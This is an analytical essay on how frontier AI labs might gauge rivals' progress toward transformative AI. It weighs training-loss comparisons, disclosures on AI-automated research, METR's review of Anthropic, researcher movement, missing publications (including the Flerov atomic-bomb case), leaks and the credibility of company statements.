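Anthropic became the second frontier lab to release such figures when Kaplan published its loss curve on December 4. Its best loss was 0.225, compared with OpenAI's 0.732, but the difference doesn't show which lab is ahead. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that outsiders can compare only the shapes of the curves, because each lab used its own data and units.

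The three-token example shows how much units matter. Suppose a second model splits "total" into two tokens but gives the whole line the same probability. The sum is still 2.303, but the model divides it by four, so its log-perplexity is 0.576 instead of 0.768. It looks much better without predicting the line any better. Dividing by the length of the text in bytes removes the problem:

bits per byte = (N × L) / (B × ln 2)

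B is the number of bytes. The line has 13, counting the space, so both models score 2.303 / (13 × 0.693) = 0.26 bits per byte. If an average token in OpenAI's code covered four bytes, a log-perplexity of 0.76 would be 0.27 bits per byte, well within the range of Anthropic's published values. That wouldn't show that the labs are equal, because the labs' code also differs, but the difference in units could account for the entire gap.

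A fair test would also need:

- The same text for every lab, written after all the models' training data ends. An outside body would have to keep it sealed, since a lab could otherwise train on it.
- Several kinds of text, and plenty of each, so that a lab that trains mostly on code has no special advantage.
- Base models at the same stage, tested before reinforcement learning and with the same amount of preceding text to read.
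- A separate measure of ability after all training, because two labs with equal losses may be far apart by then.

A lab could still make itself look worse than it is on a sealed test, even though the test would stop it from looking better. Kaplan argues that a lab can raise its measured loss with almost no downside, for instance by changing how it ends pretraining, because customers don't pay for low loss and reinforcement learning can make up the difference. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable. A rival that wanted Anthropic to hold back could therefore easily make itself look further behind than it is.

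Comparisons within one lab avoid most of these problems, and they help show how far internal models are ahead of released ones. Anthropic's best internal model in November had a loss of 0.225, compared with 0.237 for Fable 5.2, its best released model. That difference is about three months of progress at Anthropic's 2026 rate, or eight months at its earlier rate. OpenAI's internal model had a loss 0.029 lower than GPT-6.2 Astra's, which is about two months of progress at OpenAI's 2026 rate, or 16 months at its earlier rate.

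Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI do not appear to have published comparable figures, although several commentators have urged Google to do so. Outsiders can measure the loss of open-weight models themselves, as Ivanov did, if the developer releases the base model. Open-weight models could also partly solve the problem of private test sets. If OpenAI and Anthropic each measured the loss of the same few open-weight models on their own code and published the results, everyone could see how far each lab was ahead of a common reference, and neither lab would have to reveal its code.

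## Signs that AI is speeding up a rival's research

Benchmarks and training loss measure how good a lab's models are. Automated AI research, in which AI systems build better AI systems, could change how fast those models improve. Better models would speed up the research, which would produce better models in turn. A lab in this feedback loop could reach transformative AI much sooner than its past progress suggests, and a small lead could become a large one. Many forecasters therefore treat automated research as the strongest sign that a lab is close.

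*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for themselves. If they do, outsiders would depend on what the labs disclose. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the sample may lean towards researchers who already took the idea seriously.

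### How a three-month lead can grow

Suppose Lab A is three months ahead of Lab B, and both follow the same path. The table shows progress in months of work at the pace labs had before AI sped them up, starting from Lab B's present position. AI doubles a lab's pace when the lab reaches 3 on this scale, and doubles it again at 9 and at 15.

| Months from now | Lab A's progress | Lab B's progress | Gap |
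|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| 4.5 | 15 | 6 | 9 |
| 6 | 27 | 9 | 18 |

After six months, Lab B is still three months behind Lab A, in the sense that it will reach Lab A's current position three months from now. But Lab A's lead now equals a year and a half of progress at the old pace. If Lab B never gets the speed-up, perhaps because it lacks the chips to run enough AI researchers, it will reach that position 27 months after the start, 21 months later than Lab A did.

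A real loop could be much weaker. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, and a lab needs chips to test new ideas however quickly its AI produces them. Compute came up as a limit in 11 of the interviews by Field and colleagues. Lab B might also copy Lab A's methods. A competitor therefore needs to know whether the rival's models are improving faster, not just whether its staff use a lot of AI.

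### What the labs have disclosed

Three frontier labs have published figures on how much AI contributes to their research. Meta and SpaceXAI do not appear to have published anything comparable.

| Lab | What it reported for 2026 | How it measured this |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions in September | Counting code |
| Anthropic | Claude led 26% of research and development work in August | Ratings from Anthropic's own models |
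| OpenAI | Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October | Probably an AI classifier, as in its September report |
| Google DeepMind | No significant speed-up in its AI progress, as of October | An internal capability index |

*When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June, reports that AI was writing over 80% of the company's code as of May. In its filing to go public, Anthropic put the share at over 90%, Infobae reported in October. The filing also put daily code per engineer in the third quarter at over 45 times the 2024 level. In a September post, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February.

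OpenAI announced in its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. OpenAI published a second *Research acceleration* report (2026) in November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the agents' success rate had doubled from 23% in March to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks, and had risen from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

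Google DeepMind has made two statements that are hard to reconcile. In October it reported that its capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. It credited Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. But in an interview that The News International covered on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. The pace may have changed since October, or Kavukcuoglu may have used the term for any help from AI. A rival should probably give the index more weight than the interview, but it can't dismiss his remark, since he would know about models that the October report did not cover.

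### Why the figures can't be ranked

Anthropic's 90% and OpenAI's 46% don't show that Anthropic is ahead, because Anthropic's figure is the share of code written by AI and OpenAI's is a success rate on tasks. Even two figures about code can measure different things. Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. A change that an engineer steers and Claude writes counts as AI-written under Anthropic's measure but as needing a human under Google's, so the two labs could be working in nearly the same way.

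OpenAI's success rate also depends on which tasks its researchers choose to delegate. If they hand over 100 tasks and agents finish 46, the rate is 46%. If that success leads them to hand over 100 harder tasks as well, and agents finish 20 of those, the rate falls to 33% even though agents now complete 66 tasks instead of 46.

AI also does much of the grading. For its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, and it left out sessions with uncertain outcomes. Anthropic's 26% is based on ratings by its own models. These ratings may be accurate, but a lenient grader, like the Center for AI Safety's automated judge, would exaggerate AI's role. The 26% also depends on how Anthropic divides research into projects. Claude could lead a quarter of all projects by leading many small ones while people lead the most important ones.

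Success on benchmarks doesn't transfer directly to a lab's daily work. In tests, GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a week. OpenAI released it in September, but in October the company's agents completed fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that its researchers gave them. This is probably partly because benchmark tasks are self-contained, while a researcher's request may depend on unwritten knowledge. OpenAI also estimated how long its tasks would take a person instead of timing people.

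### More code is not more progress

An engineer who writes code 45 times as fast does not do research 45 times as fast, because research also involves choosing problems, waiting for experiments and interpreting results. If coding takes a fraction f of the work and AI makes it s times as fast, the overall speed-up is:

1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

If coding takes up half the time on a project, doing it 45 times as fast makes the whole project 1.96 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double the pace.

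In June, Anthropic reported an eightfold rise in code per engineer, though The Decoder noted that the real productivity gain was unclear. In a personal analysis that some colleagues dispute, Thomas Kwa of METR reasoned that if every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, and that work had taken half of an engineer's time, total code could never more than double. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that engineers are writing code they would not have bothered with before. Some of it will be useful, such as quick tests of doubtful ideas, but on average it is probably worth less than the code they wrote when coding took longer.

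In a poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median estimate was that they got about four times as much done with AI, which is half the increase in code. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) points out this difference.

Spending on agents is also a poor guide to research speed. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's median researcher used over $600 of AI a day at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 in October, while the heaviest users reached $23,000. Heavy use may reflect better results, or only more agents running in parallel on longer attempts. OpenAI also recorded more experiments per researcher than ever before, but acknowledged that its compute supply had grown a lot. It expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind these metrics.

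### METR's review of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence about any lab's pace. The equivalent of about 2.5 full-time METR employees spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, with much better access than any competitor would have. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use.

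METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

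The 1.9 estimate is less certain than its range suggests. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

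Readers also can't check most of the case, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A competitor therefore has to trust METR's judgement. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) says METR has some independence because it takes no payment for its evaluations, though the companies it works with give it access and free use of their models.

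Outsiders who tested only released models could easily have missed the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models' results could also be explained by a single jump with the first Claude Mythos model and otherwise steady progress. The scores of unreleased models made that explanation much harder to defend and raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, in a recent Anthropic report, to 1.9.

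The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts mainly because of METR's estimate, so its new dates are not a second measurement of Anthropic's pace.

### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

METR's result matters for Anthropic's promises because Anthropic defines a highly capable model partly by a doubling of the pace. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but thought it fell short of a doubling. The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

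In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but also found it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. By the time Anthropic filed to go public in October, it expected that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), thinks Anthropic has already met it.

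If Cotra is right, Anthropic has satisfied the first condition of its "in the lead" scenario. Its duty to delay would then depend on whether it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model. The disclosures from OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't provide that evidence. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but it could cross Anthropic's threshold earlier, which requires only a doubled pace, not full automation.

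### How much faster the researchers must be working

Cotra argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger increase in the speed of Anthropic's researchers. The argument has two steps.

The first separates progress in algorithms from growth in compute. In Anthropic's example, doubling the pace of progress turns a ninefold gain in a year into an 81-fold one. If compute still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which would normally take three years. Cotra uses a range of two to three times the normal pace, to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and how much of it comes from AI.

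The second step separates researchers' labour from the compute they use for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

pace of algorithmic progress = √(labour × experiment compute)

All three quantities are multiples of their normal levels. With no extra compute, doubling the pace of algorithmic progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because researchers have already used up the easier ideas. Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly 12-fold speed-up from internal models, which is close, although such self-reports are unreliable.

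The result depends heavily on the assumption of equal importance. If labour's weight is 70% instead of 50%, tripling the pace takes only about five times as much labour. If its weight is 30%, it takes almost 40 times as much. Nobody has measured the weight well, so Cotra's argument is more useful for explaining why a modest speed-up in models could reflect a dramatic change inside a lab than for estimating the size of that change.

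The more worrying possibility is that each improvement speeds up the next. Cotra thinks a naive extrapolation would then lead to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the coming year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of the bottlenecks.

### Milestones that would change researchers' minds

Field and colleagues asked their interviewees what they would expect to see if AI were about to speed up AI research rapidly. Coding ability came up eight times, often with METR's time horizons. One researcher at a frontier lab named a horizon of 40 hours as an important milestone and thought it might be another five doublings away. GPT-6 Astra reached about that level a year later. Demonstrations, such as an AI system training a small model almost entirely by itself, came up five times. One interviewee wanted to see AI make researchers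 ten times as productive, which is roughly what Cotra thinks has happened at Anthropic.

Fifteen interviewees distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. A PhD student's milestone would be an AI that proposed a new approach to post-training and showed that it worked on a model of about 30 billion parameters. A researcher at a large technology company would be persuaded by models that got better at judging research ideas, especially in fields outside their training.

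*TasteVal*, by Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), tested how well models design experiments and draw conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The same coding agent ran the experiments for every model. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. Models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, when the best model would have been about a quarter as efficient as the experts.

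If that advantage carried over to a lab's own experiments, it would be like having 2.3 times as much experiment compute. In Cotra's formula, this would make algorithmic progress about 1.5 times as fast without any new chips. That would weaken the main objection to the feedback loop, which is that experiments will hold it back. Competitors can also run tests like TasteVal on a rival's public models without permission.

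Anthropic's own data shows the same improvement. The company compared Claude's choice of next step with the researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the choices matched 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

But other tests of judgement were less favourable to AI. Models designed AI evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful, and Epoch AI found that models relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out key findings. TasteVal's tasks may be easier because they have measurable results, and eight of them can't represent all of AI research. In particular, they don't test whether models can choose problems worth solving, because someone had already chosen these eight.

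### Telling real acceleration from busier engineers

The most useful single measurement would be how quickly a lab reduces the compute it needs to reach a given level of ability. The central estimate for the whole field is a halving every eight months. If a lab writes ten times as much code but still takes eight months to halve its compute needs, the extra code has not sped up its algorithmic progress. If the time falls below three months, its algorithms are improving about three times as fast, which is the speedup needed to double overall progress in Cotra's argument. The measurement should include internal models, and the lab should report how much compute it spends on experiments, since more chips could also speed up the search for better algorithms.

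This would establish that research had sped up, but not that AI was the cause. To test that, a lab could withhold AI from randomly chosen research teams and compare their progress with that of the other teams. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar comparison to define automated research. It counts most of a lab's research and engineering as automated by AI agents if losing the agents would hurt productivity more than laying off half of the researchers and engineers. No lab in a race would willingly do without its agents for months. It would lose less progress by giving some teams the newest internal model and others a model from six months earlier.

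METR has run randomised trials of this kind, though on programming tasks and outside the frontier labs. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 programmers work on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. A random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

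The slowdown finding is out of date because the models tested were far weaker than those of 2026. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions newer data suggesting that programmers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, although the range of uncertainty still included no effect. METR considered this estimate unreliable because many participants held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the trial would have understated its benefit. Recruiting people for such trials also gets harder as AI becomes more useful.

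Labs often rely on what their staff report, so differences between what staff believe and what measurements show still matter when judging a lab. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic based its February conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate entry-level research mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR (2026) found in May that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk, because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. The employees could have either overestimated or underestimated the model's ability.

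A competitor should give these kinds of evidence very different weights. Suppose it thinks AI would be 95% likely to write over 90% of a rival's code if the rival were close to AGI, and 85% likely if not. The likelihood ratio is 1.1, so this evidence would raise a 20% estimate that the rival is close to only 22%. A finding like METR's might be 60% likely if the rival were close and 15% likely otherwise. That ratio is 4, which would raise the same estimate to 50%. A lab that started at 25% would end at 57%, which passes the better-than-even threshold in OpenAI's Charter.

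## Hiring, publications and leaks

METR could study Anthropic's research because the company gave it access. A competitor has to rely on what it can learn when a lab's staff change jobs, publish papers or talk to journalists. These sources sometimes reveal work that satellite images and benchmarks can't, but ordinary commercial motives also produce most of the same signs.

### Job advertisements

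A job advertisement can show what a lab plans to work on long before it releases anything. In April 2025, 404 Media reported that Google DeepMind was advertising for a scientist to research what comes after AGI. This was good evidence that DeepMind's managers took AGI seriously, but very weak evidence that they were close to it. Google can easily afford to pay one scientist to prepare for something that might be ten years away.

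A change in hiring could be more informative. A lab that expected its models to replace its researchers within months would have less reason to recruit people who need a year to become useful. But a lab short of money would also stop hiring, and a lab close to full automation might keep recruiting because its managers didn't yet trust the models.

### How researchers move between labs

The best public figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Nolan (2026) reports the results in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*.

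| Lab | Hires per departure | Period | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 | 2025 | 152% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 | 2025 | 97% |
| Meta | 3 | 2025 | Not reported |
| Google DeepMind | About 2 | Third quarter of 2026 | 27% |

DeepMind's ratio was about 12 in the second quarter of 2023, so its position has clearly worsened. The gap between the labs is harder to interpret, because a fast-growing lab has a high ratio even if its staff are no more loyal. If g is a lab's yearly growth and d is the share of its staff who leave each year, then:

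hires per departure = (g + d) / d

If 10% of staff left each lab every year, Anthropic's ratio would be about 16 and DeepMind's 3.7, so growth alone could explain much of the difference. *#2 AI Labs*, an online thread quoting a 2025 talent report, gives retention rates of 80% at Anthropic, 78% at DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. In the same report, however, almost 11 engineers moved from DeepMind to Anthropic for every one who moved the other way.

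Zeki also found that 19.2% of the people who left DeepMind in the past year specialised in large language models and multimodal systems, compared with 15.6% of those who joined. Zeki called this a "net loss", but it compares shares, and the number of these specialists at DeepMind probably didn't fall. At two hires per departure, DeepMind would have gained about 31 of them for every 19 it lost.

Researchers have many reasons to change labs that don't depend on which lab is closest to AGI. Current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan about large cash offers, low morale, frustration with Google's place in the AI race and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public. Fortune (2025) mentioned Anthropic's flexible working, its commitment to safety and Claude's popularity with developers.

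The departure of well-known researchers can mislead a rival. In August 2026 DeepMind's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with several senior colleagues to found a startup, and Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of the lab. Within weeks, Google gave its partners Gemini 4 Argon, which almost matched GPT-6 Astra on Epoch AI's index. A competitor judging Google by the departures might have concluded that it was falling behind. The people who left may well have helped build Argon, in which case the effect of losing them will only show in later models.

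Senior departures are probably weak evidence that a lab is not close to transformative AI, since people who expect to share in building AGI have strong reasons to stay. Resignations over safety may suggest that it is close. Counts of well-known moves add little because they are unreliable. Keenable's *frontier lab talent flows* (2026), an automated tally of press reports, lists 51 moves between frontier labs from January 2025 to late August 2026, while Keenable's *The talent war runs one way* (2026) lists 14 for the same period.

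### Why movement shrinks leads

A researcher who changes labs knows which ideas worked at the old one and, perhaps more usefully, which expensive ideas failed. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

Suppose that 50 people at a lab understand an important new method. Each has a 10% chance of leaving within a year, and 60% of leavers go to one of three direct rivals, as at DeepMind. Each person then has about a 3% chance of joining one of those rivals within six months. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is:

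1 − 0.97⁵⁰ = 78%

If only five people understand the method, the chance is 14%. A lab can therefore protect its lead by telling fewer staff about the method, though this will probably slow their work. The actual risk may vary over time, because colleagues often leave together. In the summer of 2026, two AlphaFold researchers followed John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, from DeepMind to Anthropic.

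Labs that recruit the most from their competitors learn the most about them, so Anthropic probably knows more about DeepMind than DeepMind knows about Anthropic. This could help Anthropic judge whether it has a clear lead. But a recruit's knowledge soon goes out of date, especially if the old employer enforces a waiting period. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had stopped some British staff from joining competitors for up to a year after they left.

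Trade-secret law also limits what a lab may learn from its recruits. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, a company can sue a competitor that obtains a secret and knows, or should know, that someone broke a duty of confidence to reveal it. The Act allows reverse engineering and independent discovery, and people may take their general skills to a new job. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have their headquarters, refuses to enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor. A researcher can therefore move straight from OpenAI to Anthropic but can't legally tell Anthropic the training loss of an unreleased OpenAI model.

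In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI staff to get xAI's secrets. A judge dismissed the first version of the complaint in February 2026 because it did not allege misconduct by OpenAI itself. A lab that systematically asked its recruits how close their old employers were to AGI would give those employers the evidence that xAI lacked. The Act protects employees who confidentially report a suspected violation of the law to the government, but not those who tell a competitor.

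### Counting papers and citations

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) describes the statistical analysis of publications as a widely used way to forecast technology. An analyst counts a lab's papers on each subject, follows the trend and uses citations as a rough measure of influence. A jump in papers on reinforcement learning, for example, might show that a lab is putting more effort into it. Citations take longer to become useful because other researchers first have to read a paper and publish their own work, and the lab may have released several new models by then.

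Paper counts are a good guide to how much research a lab does only if the lab publishes a steady share of it. Suppose a lab doubles its research but cuts the share it publishes from 60% to 20%. It will publish a third fewer papers, and an analyst who counts them will think its research is slowing down.

The frontier labs have become much more secretive. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, its training data and the compute used. The Financial Times reported in April 2025, according to Nolan, that DeepMind had tightened its internal reviews and introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Researchers found it harder to publish valuable techniques or reveal weaknesses in Google's products, the information a competitor would most want.

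Zeki's researchers think these rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to scientists who want to publish. If so, DeepMind's missing papers and some of its departures have the same cause, so a competitor shouldn't count them as independent signs of trouble.

### Georgy Flerov and the missing papers

Missing papers can sometimes reveal more than published ones. Rudolf Peierls, whose calculations helped start the British atomic bomb project, described the best-known example in 1995, reviewing David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* for The New York Review of Books.

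The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov helped discover in 1940 that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own. By early 1942 he was in the air force, and Soviet nuclear research had almost stopped. Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing new papers on nuclear physics and concluded that the United States had a secret project. In April he wrote to Stalin, urging him to restart the Soviet research.

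Flerov was right, but the same conclusion would have been mostly wrong 18 months earlier. Spencer Weart explained in Physics Today (1976) that American physicists had begun the silence themselves. In June 1940 Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send fission papers to a committee of scientists, which held back the sensitive ones without any government involvement. The bomb project hardly existed then. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official history, puts all the uranium projects approved by November 1941 at about $300,000, when one radar laboratory had a budget of several million. The government didn't decide to expand the work until December 1941.

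The journals would have published fewer papers even without a bomb project. So many physicists had switched to other war work that Breit's committee soon received almost no papers. The censorship was also public knowledge, since TIME reported it during the war and mentioned that *The Physical Review* was appearing half as often as before.

Germany also stopped publishing its nuclear research. *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) describes how the German project began to stall in 1942 and had become marginal by 1943. Someone who looked only at the journals could not have told which country would build the bomb.

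Flerov's letter also probably didn't change much. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, nobody knows whether Stalin ever saw it, and Soviet spies had already obtained a British report that a bomb was feasible.

The silence was better at hiding results. Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so a reactor could use graphite. Fermi thought secrecy was absurd but agreed to withhold the figure. German physicists got the measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. A reader who noticed the gap in the journals, as Flerov did, still couldn't have worked out the figure.

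### Could silence reveal a secret AI project?

Flerov could notice the silence because physicists had published freely until then. If AI labs still published freely, a lab close to AGI might have a 60% chance of going quiet about its main methods, and any other lab a 10% chance. The likelihood ratio would be 6, so silence would raise the estimated probability that the lab is close to AGI from 20% to 60%. In 2026 the chances might be 90% and 75%, because labs have commercial reasons to keep quiet whether or not they are close. The ratio would then be 1.2, and silence would raise the estimate only from 20% to 23%.

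A lab's silence could still be informative if it stops publishing on one subject but continues to publish on related ones, while its rivals keep publishing on all of them. Neither a general policy of secrecy nor a loss of interest in the field would explain this.

A competitor should then find out what happened to the people who used to write the papers. The paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, had 29 authors, 13 of whom have left the company. The Financial Times reported in July that DeepMind had moved most of the 29 to other work over the previous year. If DeepMind publishes less about proteins, these staff changes are a more likely reason than a secret breakthrough. It would be more suspicious if a whole team stayed in the same jobs at a lab and stopped publishing all at once.

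### How accurate leaks have been

Three leaks about unreleased models are old enough to check.

In November 2023, the week OpenAI's board fired Altman and he returned, Reuters reported that researchers had written to the board about a powerful discovery. Reuters had not seen the letter. Some people at OpenAI thought a project called Q* might be a breakthrough towards AGI, although it could only solve mathematics problems at the level of schoolchildren. Altman soon called the report an "unfortunate leak", which more or less confirmed that the project existed.

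In October 2024 The Verge reported that OpenAI planned to release a model called Orion by December. Altman called the report "fake news", but in February 2025 he announced that Orion would come out as GPT-4.5.

In the 2026 case, Anthropic mistakenly left a draft announcement where outsiders could find it. Fortune reported in March that the draft described Claude Mythos as the most powerful model the company had developed. Anthropic confirmed that it was testing the model and announced it 12 days later, for selected organisations only.

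| Leak | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Q* | OpenAI had a promising new method for solving mathematics problems | Right. The work led to the reasoning model o1 about ten months later |
| Q* | It might be a breakthrough towards AGI | Right that it was important, but no lab had AGI two years later |
| Q* | The researchers' letter contributed to Altman's dismissal | Unsupported. An outside review blamed a loss of trust instead of safety concerns |
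| Orion | OpenAI had a new model with this name | Right, despite Altman's reply |
| Orion | OpenAI would release it by December 2024 | Wrong by about two months |
| Mythos | Anthropic had a model well ahead of its earlier ones, especially at hacking | Right |

All three leaks were right that something existed, but they were less reliable about dates and consequences. The most accurate one, about Mythos, came from the company's own document but gave rivals less than two weeks' warning. The Q* leak gave them ten months' warning but much less information. These three famous cases also make leaks look more reliable than they are, because people soon forget rumours that come to nothing.

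The alarming Q* leak came from a lab that was more than two years from AGI, so a likelihood ratio of 3 for a leak about a very capable internal model seems too high. With a ratio of 1.5, such a leak would raise a 20% estimate to 27%.

Too much suspicion can also delay action on accurate intelligence. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview*, Holloway says the British report that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, but nobody acted on it. The German army was advancing on the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran Soviet intelligence, suspected a trap because his spies' information seemed too good. Stalin ordered a study of a uranium bomb only in September 1942, after information about German work had arrived by another route. When Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge of the Soviet project, read the British report, he could tell that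 very good physicists had written it.

A lab could check a leaked training method by trying it on a small model. But if the lab knew the method was stolen, the test could break trade-secret law. Reading a press report that researchers are alarmed carries much less legal risk, but the report gives the lab nothing to test.

### What the speaker has to gain

Companies also make public statements about their own progress. A statement is more trustworthy if the speaker would lose something by lying, or loses something by telling the truth. The table lists kinds of statements from least to most trustworthy.

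| Kind of statement | Example from 2026 | The speaker's incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | OpenAI's leaders invoked the arrival of AGI when GPT-6 Astra came out | Excitement sells the product, and a vague claim is hard to disprove |
| Executive forecast | Musk predicted that Grok 5 would pass Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months | Optimism attracts investors and staff, and being wrong costs little |
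| Securities filing | Anthropic reported what it spends on compute | Investors can sue over false statements |
| Admission against interest | Musk said that Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Opus 5.5 | It makes his own product look worse |

Musk made both the forecast and the admission on November 10, according to International Business Times UK, but the admission deserves much more weight. He was describing a model that his company had built but not yet released, so he knew things about it that outsiders could not test. The forecast is less credible because a year earlier he had expected Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026, and it still wasn't out.

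Even so, the admission partly served his interests. SpaceX, which owns xAI, rents computing power to Anthropic, so it gains if customers think highly of Claude. Making xAI look weak could also encourage Anthropic to hold back, which would give xAI more time even if the admission lost it customers.

Securities filings are reliable mainly about the past. When a US company first sells shares to the public, it is liable to investors for important false statements in its registration documents, even if the mistake was honest. Lawyers and auditors therefore check figures such as Anthropic's compute spending, or the share of its code that Claude writes. The law also encourages companies to list everything that might go wrong, since investors can't easily complain about a danger they were warned of, so a warning in a filing is much weaker evidence than a figure.

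For Anthropic, Musk's admission is some evidence that it is ahead of SpaceXAI, but Grok 5 may be much better than Grok 4.8.

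## Judging a rival's safety culture

Even if a lab knew exactly how close its rival was to AGI, it might not know whether its own promise applied. The promise in OpenAI's Charter covers only a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project", and Anthropic will match its competitors' precautions only if it has strong evidence of how good those precautions are. Both companies would have to judge how a rival behaves when outsiders aren't watching.

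### Care and good intentions

The Charter's two conditions mean different things. A safety-conscious lab works hard to prevent unintended harm. It tests its models, guards them against theft and holds them back when something looks wrong. A value-aligned lab wants to use AGI for good ends, which in the Charter means benefiting all of humanity and not concentrating power unduly.

A lab can be safety-conscious without being value-aligned. For example, a dictator's lab might test every model for a year and never release one that fails, but plan to use AGI to keep the dictator in power forever. Help from OpenAI would only make that plan more likely to work. A charity that wants to give everyone free medicine but doesn't monitor its training runs is value-aligned but not safety-conscious. OpenAI might be able to fix that by lending the charity safety staff and methods.

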